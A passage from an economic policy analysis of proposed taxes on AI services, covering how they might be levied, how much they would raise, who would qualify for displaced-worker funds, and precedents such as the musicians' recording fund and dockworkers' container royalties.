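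Even a well-chosen fixed charge per token would soon be too high, because token prices keep falling. The AI Daily Brief, a newsletter, puts the fall at roughly 200-fold a year for two years. It argues that a fixed tax would either become confiscatory or, if lawmakers cut it in step with prices, stop raising money. The 200-fold figure probably describes the fall in price for a given level of ability. Many buyers move to better models as they appear, so the average price they pay falls more slowly.

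In the invented example below, the charge is 30 cents per million tokens, or 3% of the starting price. The price then falls tenfold twice, and use grows fivefold each time.

| Price per million tokens | Tokens sold | Customers' spending | Fixed charge as share of price | Fixed charge raises | 3% of revenue raises |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $10.00 | 100 trillion | $1 billion | 3% | $30 million | $30 million |
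| $1.00 | 500 trillion | $500 million | 30% | $150 million | $15 million |
| $0.10 | 2,500 trillion | $250 million | 300% | $750 million | $7.5 million |

The fixed charge could not raise $750 million in practice, because customers who had to pay 40 cents for something worth 10 cents would use far less of it. The 3% levy stays in proportion to the price, but it raises less money even as people use 25 times as much AI. If job losses depend on how much work AI does rather than how much companies pay for it, a levy on revenue could raise the least money when cheap AI is displacing the most people.

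That outcome depends on use growing more slowly than prices fall. If use grew twentyfold each time, spending would double and so would the income from the 3% levy. So far, the market has been closer to this second case, with AI companies' revenue rising quickly while prices fell. Revenue therefore looks like the better base, but a government should not assume that income from the levy will always rise with displacement.

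Tokens are also a poor unit for a fixed charge because companies count them differently. Irwin, Wu and Barez (2026) point out in *Position: Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* that the same sentence breaks into different numbers of tokens in different models and languages. They would charge a percentage of the bill, with separate rates for different families of models. A company can also misreport how many tokens it used, because customers cannot see the whole process behind an answer. Irwin and colleagues would have cloud companies check the count for the government. If that failed, the cloud companies would apply a tax rate based on average use and, as a last resort, inspect the system from the inside.

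A levy on computing power avoids counting tokens but falls on building AI as well as using it. Korinek and Lockwood compare it to taxing steel during the industrial revolution. If it applied only to the computing used for training, its base would also shrink as training became more efficient, according to the Tax Policy Center's *AI Tax Debate Misses The Threat That's Already Here*.

A government could instead charge employers who lay people off. Ramzanali's list of 34 possible taxes includes a layoff tax and a surcharge for displaced workers. These come closest to charging whoever caused the harm, but often the employer did not cause it. If a start-up with five staff and a lot of AI took customers from a company that then had to lay off 200 people, the company would owe the layoff tax and the start-up would owe nothing.

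### AI without a price

Casar's token measure matters mainly for AI that nobody pays for separately. At the starting rates, a company owes either 3% of its AI revenue or 2% of the market value of its tokens, whichever is larger. Suppose a company earns $100 million from AI, and the tokens it sells have the same market value. It owes $3 million, because 2% of the token value is only $2 million. If free users consume tokens worth another $40 million, the token amount rises to $2.8 million, and the company still owes $3 million. The token measure takes over only when all its tokens are worth more than $150 million, so free use is in effect exempt up to half the value of paid use.

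This assumes that the tax covers the tokens a company processes, as PRIA describes it. The sponsors' summary, *Casar Leads Introduction of New Bill To Protect Workers* (Office of Rep. Greg Casar, 2026), instead refers to the tokens that companies "sell". Under that wording, the token measure would exclude free chatbots and a company's internal use, and would rarely exceed the revenue measure. Whether the tax covers tokens processed or tokens sold could matter more than whether the rate is 2% or 3%.

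Bundled products raise a similar question. The seller of a $30-a-month office software package that includes an AI assistant can claim that it earns nothing from the AI. Officials could value the tokens at the price of the same model sold separately. If a customer used two million tokens at $3 per million, they would be worth $6, and a 2% levy would be 12 cents. But some companies offer large discounts to big customers, and others never sell the model they put in their software, so the market value would often be an estimate.

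A software company that resells tokens in its own product could also owe the tax as a seller of access, so the Treasury would need a rule crediting it for tax the AI company had already paid, as value-added tax does.

Many AI companies use their own models to write software or answer customers' questions. A levy on revenue would not cover this use because it involves no sale. A levy on the value of tokens processed would cover it, and so might help the AI companies' own staff whom the models replace. However, the company would be reporting its own use, and the tax office would have no customer invoices to check the report against.

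Casar would also tax open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, by charging companies that run them to reduce workforce costs. This closely fits the levy's purpose but would be very hard to enforce. If a law firm starts drafting contracts with a downloaded model and does not replace two clerks who retire the next year, it may have cut its workforce costs or may have had less work. The firm would also have an incentive to tell the tax office that it used the model to improve the quality of its contracts.

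The rule also treats similar users differently. A hospital that pays an AI company for help with patient notes bears whatever share of the levy the company adds to its price, while one that downloads a model for the same work and keeps all its staff owes nothing. Irwin and colleagues list self-hosted models among the problems researchers still have to solve.

Weinberg's 10% levy could lead some large users to run their own models if AI companies passed on the full amount. Critics also argue that American businesses would buy from foreign AI companies, which The AI Daily Brief calls a subsidy for foreign providers. That would be true if the levy applied only to American companies. If it applied to all sales to American customers, foreign sellers would owe it too, as they owe value-added tax in other countries.

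### The dispute over taxing business inputs

Economists who accept a charge on AI often object to charging businesses for using it. Korinek and Lockwood would tax consumer chatbots and AI assistants but exempt AI used in manufacturing or research. Korinek is an unpaid member of an economic advisory council at Anthropic, which had no say in their recommendations.

Suppose a clerk costs an insurance company $50,000 a year, an AI service can do the same work for $48,000, and there are no other taxes. The insurer chooses the AI, and the clerk is free to do something else. A 10% levy, if the AI company adds it to the price in full, raises the cost of the service to $52,800, so the insurer keeps the clerk. The same work now uses $2,000 more of the economy's resources, and the government collects nothing because the insurer did not buy the AI.

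A tax on what households pay for insurance does not have this effect. The tax is the same whichever method the insurer uses, so the insurer still picks the cheaper one and the government still raises revenue. In 1971, Peter Diamond and James Mirrlees showed more generally that, under certain conditions, a government that has to raise money from imperfect taxes should still avoid taxing the inputs that businesses buy from each other.

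Korinek and Lockwood's advice applies while people still consume most of what the economy produces. If AI systems came to run companies themselves and reinvest nearly all their earnings, there would be little consumption to tax, and the economists think governments might have to tax the systems' accumulation of resources directly.

Supporters of an AI levy reply that other taxes already affect the insurer's choice. American employers pay payroll taxes on wages, which Weinberg puts at roughly 10%, but not on AI. Casar describes the saving from automating a job as "functionally a tax break". Suppose now that the AI service costs $53,000 and the clerk costs $50,000 before tax. Payroll tax raises the clerk's cost to $55,000, so the insurer switches to the AI, which uses $3,000 more of the economy's resources. A 10% levy would correct this distortion by raising the cost of the AI to $58,300, making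 the clerk the cheaper choice again.

The Tax Foundation denies that the tax system favours automation. A company can immediately deduct a worker's full pay from its taxable profit, while historically it has had to spread the deduction for a machine over several years. This argument is right about corporate income tax but does not address payroll tax. The timing of deductions also matters less to a company that rents AI, because it can usually deduct the bill immediately, as it does wages. It matters more to the owners of data centres, who can now deduct the full cost of much of their equipment at once.

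Ramzanali thinks the tax system favours capital over wages more widely, because investors pay lower taxes on their gains than workers do on their pay. Wamhoff, Hughes and Frankel of the Institute on Taxation and Economic Policy, an American research group, agree. According to Leddy, the institute would change those rules directly. A direct fix makes economic sense if the problem is the difference between two taxes. Cutting payroll tax would be the most direct fix, but the tax raises about $1.8 trillion a year, according to Congressional Budget Office figures quoted by Bloomberg Government, and pays for pensions and health care. No AI levy currently proposed could replace that revenue.

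At the rates in these proposals, a levy would seldom change an employer's choice between a worker and AI, which is the effect both arguments mostly concern. If an AI service can do a clerk's $50,000 job for $10,000, a 3% levy adds $300 to its cost and Weinberg's 10% adds $1,000. The employer saves $5,000 in payroll tax by replacing the clerk, so the levy would have to reach 50% to cancel that saving. Even then, the AI would cost $15,000 and the clerk $55,000. A small levy would therefore save few jobs and prevent few efficient uses of AI, because it would change the decision only where the two costs were already close.

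Casar wants the tax to slow job losses, and calls slower adoption "a feature as much as a bug". The Tax Policy Center replies that a tax that greatly reduces AI use destroys its own base, while one that raises real money probably does little to slow AI. Casar's tax rate would rise with unemployment, which would shift the bill from raising money towards slowing adoption. If the higher rate worked, employers would buy less AI, so each percentage point of tax would raise less for the jobs programme.

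Exempting business use causes the greatest difficulty for a fund meant to help displaced workers. When a company replaces its clerks with AI, it buys the AI as a business input. Korinek and Lockwood would exempt that purchase but tax personal use, such as asking a chatbot for a recipe. Irwin and colleagues support the same exemption. Steyer's campaign instead wanted to tax large-scale corporate use and not consumers, and Casar suggested in May that big corporations should pay a higher rate than individuals.

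Both positions are reasonable because they concern different questions. A government that just needs money can raise it from consumers without discouraging useful AI, then use it to pay displaced workers, who do not need the money to come from their former employer. But a levy on consumers alone has a narrower base, so it needs a higher rate to raise the same amount, and many voters would find it unfair that households pay while the companies saving on wages do not. Economists would say that households pay part of a business levy anyway, through higher prices.

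Other critics would tax profits instead, because a company would still benefit from using AI and pay only on what it earns from it. Casar answers that corporate profits may have nothing to do with AI, and that his tax works even if employers lay people off before the AI companies show a profit. Kelly's tax on excess profits comes closest to what Korinek and Lockwood recommend for companies with market power. A tax on earnings beyond those needed to justify an investment does not discourage the investment, if officials can identify those earnings.

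### Levies for authors

Authors have a separate claim on AI revenue, because developers trained their models on books, songs, pictures and journalism, often without paying. Two proposals would compensate authors through a compulsory charge.

Martin Senftleben, a professor of copyright law at the University of Amsterdam, proposed a levy in *Generative AI and Author Remuneration* (2023). Providers of AI systems that produce text, music or images would pay it because their products can replace human work. Collecting societies would put the money into social and cultural funds that improve authors' living and working conditions. Because the levy would apply to output, developers could not avoid it by training their models in another country. No country appears to have adopted the proposal.

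In December 2025 a committee under India's Department for Promotion of Industry and Internal Trade recommended that AI developers be allowed to train on any copyrighted work to which they had lawful access. Authors could not refuse, but would have a right to royalties once the developer began to earn money from the model. A government-appointed committee would set the rate, and a single central body would collect the money and distribute it through collecting societies and similar organisations. Nasscom, the Indian technology industry association, dissented, favouring an exception that would let developers train without paying. The department took public comments until early 2026. The plan would require a change to India's copyright law.

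The committee suggested charging a share of a developer's worldwide revenue. If a company earned $10 billion worldwide and $200 million of it in India, a 1% royalty would come to $100 million, half its Indian revenue. The company might well stop selling there. The EU's rule for streaming services avoids this problem by letting each country count only the revenue earned from its own audience.

The Indian royalty pays for material the developer used, so a novelist whose sales are rising has as good a claim to it as one whose sales have collapsed. A displaced worker's claim to support depends on her loss and ends when she finds another job that pays as well. Low unemployment would therefore undermine the case for a workers' levy but not the case for royalties.

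Senftleben's argument is much closer to the one for displaced workers, because it also relies on people losing income to AI. Its weakness is that it covers only one group of them. A translator who loses commissions would benefit from Senftleben's funds, while an accounts clerk who suffers the same harm would get nothing. Copyright gives the translator a legal route that the clerk lacks, and collecting societies already exist to receive money on her behalf.

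Some politicians mix the two claims. Jacobs argued for the Casar bill partly because companies profit from "AI systems trained on human work", so workers deserve a share. This better supports paying the people who wrote the training data than paying everyone who loses a job. Many laid-off warehouse staff contributed little or nothing to the data, and many people who did contribute still have their jobs. Laid-off workers have a stronger claim to support if it rests on the loss of their jobs.

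The difference between a royalty and a workers' fund also affects who must receive the money. Copyright treaties generally require a country to treat foreign authors like its own, so India would probably have to pay any royalty to American novelists too. A country with a workers' fund could limit it to people who had lost jobs there. A government that adopted both would charge the same AI revenue twice, and authors and workers would compete for the money whenever companies asked for a lower total rate.

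## How much a levy on AI services would raise

At current sales, a 3% levy on what American customers pay for AI would raise about $3 billion a year. That would pay about 128,000 people half a year of benefit at three quarters of an ordinary wage. A 10% levy would raise up to $10 billion and support about 427,000 people. The estimate comes from a short multiplication:

fund's income = taxable revenue × rate × share collected × share of spending that continues after the levy

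The government as a whole gains less than the fund, because a levy reduces income from other taxes. The largest uncertainty is in the figure for AI sales, since companies do not all count sales the same way.

### The revenue a levy could reach

OpenAI's annualised revenue was about $50 billion at the end of November 2026 (Forlini 2026, *OpenAI’s revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2’s disappointing debut*). That was about the same as two months earlier and 20% below the company's target. Anthropic's annualised revenue was about $81 billion on 31 October, according to its share filing (Ehsan 2026, *Anthropic Says Its Revenue Run Rate Jumped to an $81 Billion*).

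Neither figure is a year's sales. Anthropic multiplies the last 28 days of usage fees by 13 and adds 12 times a month's subscription fees, so unusually high usage in October is counted 13 times. Its revenue was $16,956 million in the third quarter, up from $11,555 million in the second and $1,382 million a year earlier (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*). Four quarters at the third-quarter level would total $68 billion.

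A levy applies to actual sales, which are lower than annualised revenue when a company is growing quickly. Anthropic took in $33.2 billion in the first nine months of 2026, according to *Anthropic*, a profile by Sacra, a firm that researches private companies. If the last quarter matched the October pace, the year's total would be about $53 billion. A 3% levy on that would raise $1.6 billion, compared with $2.4 billion on October's annualised revenue.

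The accounting for sales through partners changes the base even more. Mills (2026), in *OpenAI annualized revenue $20 billion less than previously reported*, explains that when a customer pays $100 for AI through a cloud company, Anthropic can record the full $100 as revenue and the cloud company's cut as an expense. OpenAI records only its own share of certain partner sales. In September, the press widely reported OpenAI's annualized revenue as $70 billion because investors had received a figure calculated with a method closer to Anthropic's. A 3% levy would raise $2.1 billion on that figure, but $1.5 billion under OpenAI's own method.

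Anthropic's revenue figure depends much less than OpenAI's on how partner sales are counted. According to the Chinese business journalist 龙 in *Anthropic 2万亿美元IPO自揭软肋*, Amazon and Google handled $2.16 billion of Anthropic's 2025 sales, or 47%, and kept about 16 cents of each dollar. If Anthropic had recorded only its own share, its revenue that year would have been about 8% lower, whereas counting partner sales in full raises OpenAI's by 40%. Lawmakers could avoid the problem by charging the levy on what the final customer pays, whichever company sends the bill.

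An American levy would also not cover sales abroad. About a third of Anthropic's 2025 revenue came from outside the United States, according to the Chinese financial site 东方财富网's *Anthropic IPO文件显示 Anthropic 2025年约三分之一营收来自美国以外市场* (2026). The table assumes the same share for OpenAI, though OpenAI's may be higher because so many people use ChatGPT.

| How the two companies' sales are counted | OpenAI | Anthropic | Total | American two thirds | 3% levy raises |
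|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Annualised figures as reported | $50 billion | $81 billion | $131 billion | $87 billion | $2.6 billion |
| Partner sales in full for both | $70 billion | $81 billion | $151 billion | $101 billion | $3.0 billion |
| Only the companies' own share for both | $50 billion | $75 billion | $125 billion | $83 billion | $2.5 billion |
| Anthropic's third quarter times four | $50 billion | $68 billion | $118 billion | $79 billion | $2.4 billion |

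Google, Microsoft, Amazon and many smaller companies also sell AI, often as part of larger products or cloud bills. Amazon's cloud business had revenue of $45.98 billion in the third quarter, but Ehsan notes that Amazon does not disclose how much came from Anthropic. Adding cloud revenue to the base would also count some money twice, because Anthropic uses its customers' payments to rent computers from Amazon and Google. A base of $100 billion is a reasonable round number for the whole American market. It probably allows too little for the other sellers, but the annualised figures behind it overstate a year's sales.

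Exempting businesses, as Korinek and Lockwood recommend, would remove most of this base. According to Sacra, customers who each spent at least $100,000 in the past year, almost certainly all businesses, provided 74% of Anthropic's revenue. OpenAI sells more to households. If half its revenue came from them, the two companies' household sales would be at most $46 billion worldwide and about $30 billion in the United States. A 3% levy on the US sales would then raise about $900 million.

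### From sales to the fund's income

A 3% levy on $100 billion would raise $3 billion if everyone pays and nobody buys less. Suppose the tax authority collects 95% of it, since a few large companies would owe most of the money, as they do under France's streaming levy. That leaves $2.85 billion.

If sellers add the whole levy to their prices, prices rise by 3.1%. If each 1% increase reduces use by 2%, which is a guess, customers buy about 6% less AI and spend 3% less in total, so the fund receives $2.76 billion. Use would fall less if sellers absorbed part of the levy. Irwin and colleagues list pass-through, the share of a levy that sellers add to their prices, among the effects that researchers still have to model.

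The levy would also reduce revenue from other taxes, because a company that pays more for AI has lower taxable profits or less money for wages. The Joint Committee on Taxation, which estimates revenue for Congress, has traditionally assumed that this loss offsets about a quarter of the yield of such a tax. On that basis, the government would gain only $2.1 billion net. The fund would still receive its $2.76 billion, because the law reserves that money for it, and the general budget would lose about $700 million. The loss might be smaller while AI companies that absorb the levy have no taxable profits.

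At a rate of 10%, the same calculation gives a larger fall in use. Spending drops by 10%, the fund receives about $8.6 billion, and the government gains $6.4 billion.

### How many people the money would support

Senator Kelly's plan would pay 75% of a worker's previous wage for 26 weeks. For a worker who earned $1,200 a week, close to the median for full-time American employees in 2025, the benefit would cost $900 × 26 = $23,400. Three billion dollars would fund about 128,000 such benefits, and $10 billion would fund about 427,000. Losses from collection and lower use would reduce these numbers to about 118,000 and 365,000, and administration would reduce them further.

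American employers laid off or discharged roughly 1.7 million people in a typical month of 2025, and more than 7 million people were unemployed. The 3% levy would support fewer than a tenth of the people laid off or discharged in one such month. A fund for displaced workers would not need to cover them all, because most of those layoffs had nothing to do with AI and many of the people found work within weeks.

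A rise in unemployment is a better test. If AI raised the American unemployment rate by one percentage point, about 1.7 million more people would be out of work. Paying each of them the benefit once would cost $40 billion, about 13 times what the 3% levy raises. The $30 billion that Kelly would put into his fund at the start equals ten years of the levy at current sales.

The fund could support more people if it only topped up ordinary unemployment insurance. If a state already paid a worker $450 a week, the fund would add $450. Each benefit would then cost the fund $11,700, and $3 billion would support about 256,000 people. The total cost would stay the same, because the state would pay the other half.

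### When the levy pays for the job losses

The levy covers the cost of job losses if AI spending per displaced worker is high enough. Raising the $23,400 for one benefit takes $780,000 of AI spending at a 3% levy, or $234,000 at 10%.

A 3% levy would cover a displaced clerk's $23,400 benefit within a year only if the employer spent $780,000 on AI, and no employer would spend that much to replace someone who earns $62,400. If AI can do the clerk's work for $10,000 a year, the levy would collect $300 a year and take 78 years to cover the benefit. A 10% levy would take more than 23 years. Even if the AI cost as much as the clerk, the 3% levy would take 12 and a half years.

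The levy is more like insurance than compensation, since most of the money comes from people and companies whose use of AI displaces nobody. A student with a chatbot subscription pays it, and so does a hospital that uses AI to write up doctors' notes and keeps all its staff. The seller charges everyone the same rate because it usually cannot tell whether a customer has cut jobs.

The fund balances only if a very small share of AI spending displaces workers. On a $100 billion base, the 3% levy raises $3 billion a year, enough for 128,000 benefits. If the AI that replaces each worker costs $10,000, replacing that many workers takes $1.3 billion, or 1.3% of all spending. If uses that newly displace workers made up 5% of spending, they would replace 500,000 people, whose benefits would cost $11.7 billion.

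The fund's finances would improve over time if job losses came slowly. The employer that replaced its clerk last year goes on paying $300 a year, while the fund pays the clerk only once. After several years of gradual losses, the fund would be collecting from many past replacements and paying only for new ones. In a sudden wave of layoffs, most of the cost would arrive before most of the income.

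The government also loses tax revenue on top of paying the benefit. Social Security and Medicare taxes take 15.3% of most wages, including the employer's half, so the government loses about $4,800 if the clerk goes half a year without her $62,400 salary. That raises the total cost to about $28,200, and a 3% levy would need $939,000 of AI spending to cover it. Lost income tax would raise both figures further. Korinek and Lockwood put labour's share of federal tax revenue at about three quarters, so any large fall in employment would cost the government far more than a small levy could replace.

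Corporate income tax recovers some of this. An employer that saves $52,400 a year by replacing the clerk owes another $11,000 in federal tax on the extra profit, more than 30 times what the 3% levy collects. That happens only if the employer is profitable and keeps the saving. If competition forces it to cut prices, customers gain instead and the government collects little.

### Growth and falling prices

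The fund's income would change quickly with the companies' sales. The table uses an American base of $100 billion and the $23,400 benefit, and leaves out losses from collection and lower use. In the fastest case, the whole market grows for a year at Anthropic's third-quarter rate.

| American sales | Base | 3% raises | People supported | 10% raises | People supported |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Households only, with businesses exempt | $30 billion | $0.9 billion | 38,000 | $3 billion | 128,000 |
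| Half the current level | $50 billion | $1.5 billion | 64,000 | $5 billion | 214,000 |
| Current level | $100 billion | $3 billion | 128,000 | $10 billion | 427,000 |
| After a year of 10% growth each quarter | $146 billion | $4.4 billion | 188,000 | $14.6 billion | 626,000 |
| After a year of 47% growth each quarter | $467 billion | $14 billion | 599,000 | $46.7 billion | 2 million |

The fastest case is possible but looks unlikely. Anthropic's revenue grew by 144% in the second quarter and 47% in the third, and the company warned investors that growth in its annualised revenue would slow, possibly sharply. OpenAI's revenue grew by 50% between the second and third quarters and then stopped growing. *OpenAI’s Revenue Is Flattening Out Right When It Desperately Needs Growth* (Landymore, 2026) reports that insiders blamed customers who had not increased their spending. A government that had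 budgeted for the summer's growth to continue would have been short of money by December.

Some of the levy's income also depends on a few buyers. Anthropic's five largest customers provided about a quarter of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026. Anthropic estimates that customers who broke its usage policy or commercial terms provided another 5–7%. It can lose sales to rule-breaking customers by enforcing its rules, and large customers can move to other suppliers. The levy would still apply if a customer moved to OpenAI, but the fund would probably lose the income if the customer started running an open-weight model itself.

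Falling prices reduce what the fund collects for each job that AI replaces. Sacra lists Anthropic's Fable 5.1 model at $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens, and the smaller Sonnet 5.5 at $2 and $10. If the smaller model could do the clerk's work with the same number of tokens, the annual cost would drop from $10,000 to $2,000. The 3% levy would then collect $60 instead of $300, while the clerk's benefit would still cost $23,400. Lower prices would also lead employers to replace people whose wages had been too low to make automation worthwhile.

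So far, extra use has more than made up for lower prices. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* that discounts and price cuts on new models took about $600 million off Anthropic's revenue between the second and third quarters. Revenue still rose by $5.4 billion, so growth in use added roughly ten times what the lower prices removed. But if sales doubled while the number of workers displaced each year tripled, the fund would have more money and still cover a smaller share of them.

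### Comparison with other levies and taxes

The AI levy's $3 billion would be large for a cultural levy. That is more than twice the roughly €1 billion that private-copying levies raise across all the countries CISAC surveyed, and many times the €155 million from France's streaming levy. But it is less than the UK's television licence raises, and about a third of what Germany's broadcasting contribution raises. Germany raises about €105 per resident because nearly every household owes the full amount, while the AI levy would raise about $9 per American.

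Device levies also need to fund much less, because they only supplement what most creators earn. Dividing $3 billion among 1.7 million newly unemployed people would give each about $1,800, or a week and a half of their old pay.

The levy would raise very little compared with the taxes that AI might erode. American payroll taxes alone raise about 600 times as much. Bloomberg Government also quotes a worst case from Windfall Trust, a non-profit concerned with AI's economic effects, in which job displacement cuts tax revenue in developed countries by 15%.

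Most other countries would raise far less than the United States. If a third of OpenAI's and Anthropic's sales are abroad, the levy's base outside the United States is about $44 billion. A country with a twentieth of that base would raise about $65 million at 3%. If that country were France, the AI levy would raise less than half as much as its streaming levy and would pay for about 2,800 benefits of $23,400.

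## Paying workers displaced by AI

Cultural levies pay broadcasters named in law or the members of collecting societies, but nobody keeps a register of people who have lost jobs to AI. A fund for displaced workers therefore needs a rule for who qualifies, and each obvious rule would either exclude some people who lost work to AI or include some who didn't.

### Four rules for who qualifies

The strictest rule would make applicants prove that they lost their jobs because of AI. The United States applied a similar rule to trade in 1962, when it created Trade Adjustment Assistance (TAA), which offered income support and training to workers who could show that imports had caused their layoffs. Leibenluft (2026), in *Lessons from past trade adjustment policies to support displaced workers*, reports that officials approved none of the 26 petitions they received in the first six years. Congress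 loosened the test in 1974, and officials certified 1.3 million workers between 1975 and 1981. Approval also depended heavily on who was in office. The rate fell from 81% in 1980 to below 15% in the next two years, after the Reagan administration took a harder line.

Proving that a worker lost a job to AI is probably harder than proving that a worker lost one to trade. Customs officers count imports, so an investigator can compare a steel mill's falling sales with the steel arriving at the ports. Nobody counts the documents that chatbots translate. To prove that it closed because its customers had switched to AI, a translation agency would have to find out how those customers now get their documents translated.

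A second rule would pay anyone laid off from an occupation on an official list. The Century Foundation, an American think tank, proposed extending TAA to automation in roughly this way. The Department of Labor would keep the list and also consider the facts of each layoff. A list speeds up decisions, but someone has to choose which occupations go on it.

Estimates of which jobs AI could affect depend on researchers' assumptions. For *Who Counts as Exposed?*, Mouchel, Bouquet and Sheffi (2026) had seven AI models rate 18,796 tasks across 923 American occupations. A task counts fully if a general AI system could halve the time it takes without lowering quality. By convention, it counts as half if that would require additional software or an AI system that can interpret images. It doesn't count at all if AI could not help that much. The researchers then weight each task by how much of the working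 day it takes.

Suppose a claims clerk spends 30% of her time on tasks that AI can speed up directly, 50% on tasks that would need new software and 20% on tasks that AI can't help with. Her exposure score is 55% under the usual convention, which gives the tasks that need new software half weight. It is 30% if they count for nothing and 80% if they count fully. If the fund's cut-off were 50%, she would qualify under two of the three assumptions. Mouchel and colleagues conclude that no data can settle which weight is right. The score also measures how much of a job AI could speed up, not whether the worker will lose it. The most widely used earlier index rated general paediatricians as 48% exposed, though few of them are about to lose their jobs.

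The third rule is to help all unemployed people, and the fourth is to pay everyone. Both avoid arguments about AI but leave little money for each person. A 3% levy might raise $3 billion in the United States, which is about $430 for each of the roughly 7 million unemployed people, or $9 per resident. The bill Senator Sanders introduced in June is closest to the fourth rule, since Roll Call reports that its fund would pay dividends to taxpayers.

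| Rule | People it wrongly leaves out | People it pays who lost nothing to AI |
|---|---|---|
| Proof that AI caused the layoff | Those who can't get evidence; people whom nobody hired in the first place | Workers whose employers blame AI for ordinary cuts |
| Layoff from a listed occupation | Staff in unlisted jobs, such as the receptionist at a translation agency that closes | Staff in listed jobs who lost them for other reasons |
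| Any unemployment | Freelancers without unemployment insurance; people who quickly took worse-paid jobs | Most unemployed people at present |
| Everyone | Nobody, though the payment may be too small to matter | Almost all recipients |

Leibenluft argues for helping displaced workers whatever the cause of their job loss, with extra support for those who face unusual difficulties. He says administrators of Trade Adjustment Assistance (TAA) spent more effort excluding ineligible workers than enrolling eligible ones. It would also be perverse to give a well-paid analyst who lost her job to AI far more than a low-paid cleaner whose employer went bankrupt. The obvious objection is cost, since American employers lay off or discharge about 1.7 million people a month.

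### What is known about layoffs and AI

The best-known count of AI layoffs comes from Challenger, Gray & Christmas, an American firm that helps laid-off staff find work. Employers announced 692,510 job cuts in the first 11 months of 2026, 41% fewer than a year earlier (Blumenfeld, 2026, *Challenger Report*). They cited AI for 142,393 of the cuts, or 21%, up from 54,694 in the same period of 2025 (Giella, 2026, *These states require companies to admit AI is taking your job*).

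Human Resources Director's *AI blamed for 112,713 job cuts* (2026) points out that these figures record the reasons employers give, not independent findings about the cause. They also count planned cuts. Procter & Gamble said in November that it would cut its product-supply workforce by 20–30% by 2030. A company can make such cuts partly by not replacing people who retire, which may leave few laid-off workers for a fund to pay.

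Since March 2025, New York has asked companies filing notice of a mass layoff to tick a box if "technological innovation or automation" contributed. By May 2026, more than 160 companies had filed notices and none had ticked the box, according to National Law Review's *New York WARN Act* (2026). The state had not made clear whether companies had to answer, or whether AI had to be the main cause or just one of several.

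Incentives probably explain part of the difference. Executives look better to investors when they say AI made job cuts possible than when they admit to having hired too many people. Ticking the box in New York brings employers no benefit and may prompt questions from officials or unions. Today's answers are also a poor guide to what employers would say if a fund's payments depended on them.

A law California passed in September will improve reporting by requiring employers to disclose when AI or other automated technology causes a mass layoff (Littler's *California Amends its WARN Act (Again)* (2026)). Giella reports that it takes effect in July 2027 and that the state will publish quarterly summaries. But the law keeps the existing size thresholds, so a dentist who replaces one receptionist will not have to report it.

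Labour statistics don't settle the question either. *AI-exposed jobs deteriorated before ChatGPT* (2026) found that prospects in the occupations most exposed to AI were already getting worse before OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. Other possible causes include rising interest rates and overhiring during the pandemic. The paper also found that graduates whose courses were more exposed to AI had shorter job searches after ChatGPT appeared. These findings don't rule out that AI has displaced many people since, and models are much more capable now, but they do mean that a fund could not assume AI caused every programmer's layoff.

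Some people lose work to AI without being laid off. *Displacement Is Endogenous* (2026) describes a simulated labour market in which AI "workers" cost 70% of a human wage and compete for openings. Companies there started with 250 positions, and AI reduced the number of people employed by about 12. When dismissals were prohibitively expensive, AI still reduced employment by five people, because it took openings that people would otherwise have filled. Of the workers who were dismissed, 94% found another job at some point. A simulation can't show how large this effect is in a real economy, but a fund that paid only laid-off staff would exclude people who were never hired, such as graduates who apply for many jobs and get none.

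### The musicians' recording fund

More than 80 years ago, American musicians won a charge on the technology that was replacing them. Radio stations and cinemas had employed many musicians, but records and film soundtracks were taking over. James Petrillo, president of the American Federation of Musicians, complained that in no other trade "does the workman create the machine which destroys him". *The Silence Was Deafening* (Mars, 2016) describes how the union's members stopped making commercial recordings on 1 August 1942. They kept up the strike despite wartime criticism, a government lawsuit and a personal request from President Roosevelt to return to work.

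Decca, which had fewer recordings in reserve than its larger rivals, settled in September 1943, and the last companies signed in November 1944. The Music Performance Trust Fund (2022), which now runs the scheme, puts the royalty at 2.5% of gross sales, while Mars says the amount depended on the record's price. More than 600 companies eventually contributed.

The fund collected about $4.5 million between 1943 and 1947 and paid wages to 45,000 musicians, an average of $100 each. Most of the money went to free concerts in places such as parks, schools and hospitals, and some went to unemployed members in good standing. The union divided the money among its branches by number of members, not by how many jobs each had lost. This avoided arguments about who had lost work to records, but a cinema pianist who had given up music and left the union would have received nothing.

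Congress objected to a union controlling so much of the employers' money, and the Taft-Hartley Act of 1947 banned such payments. The musicians stopped recording again in January 1948. After 11 months the two sides agreed on a new fund with an independent trustee. According to Wolf's *Who Paid for All those Free Concerts…?*, Samuel Rosenbaum ran it until 1970.

The Music Performance Trust Fund still exists, and royalties from companies led by Sony, Universal and Warner pay for thousands of free concerts a year (Music Performance Trust Fund's *Our Mission*). In 2004 it sponsored 11,000 performances and paid $10 million in wages, or about $900 a performance, according to AFM Local 655's *A Brief History of the Music Performance Fund*. That is useful extra income for working musicians, but it never replaced the jobs lost in cinemas and radio. Petrillo's union had claimed that recording was ruining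 the jobs of 60% of its members.

### The dockworkers' container royalties

Dockworkers on the US East Coast used to load and unload cargo piece by piece. Shipping containers let companies have other workers pack goods at an inland warehouse, then lift the whole container onto a ship. From 1960, shipping companies that used containers had to pay a royalty under their agreements with the International Longshoremen's Association (ILA), the dockworkers' union.

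The original rate was 35 cents per gross ton for conventional ships and higher for ships designed to carry containers. A 2024–2030 contract published by USMX, the employers' association, keeps the 35-cent rate for companies outside the association. It applies to containers of 20 feet or longer that workers covered by the contract have not packed and will not unpack. This ties the charge closely to the lost work, which an AI levy could not do.

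At 35 cents a ton, the charge on a 20-ton container was $7. The employers' main contract now has a larger overall charge, which rose from $5.10 to $5.45 a ton in 2018, according to the Federal Maritime Commission. At $5.45, the charge on the same container is $109. The Container Royalty Central Collection Fund, run jointly by union and employer trustees, distributes the royalties and serves more than 22,000 qualified ILA members. During a contract dispute in 2012, the employers said the previous year's payments came to about $15,500 per eligible worker.

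The container royalty goes to people who still work on the docks, so it shares gains with the remaining workforce more than it helps the displaced. From October 2021, a dockworker on the western Gulf coast had to work 1,200 hours a year, or 30 weeks full-time, to qualify, according to SAGCD-ILA's *WGMA Locals Only* (2021). Someone who lost all their shifts to containers would get no royalty.

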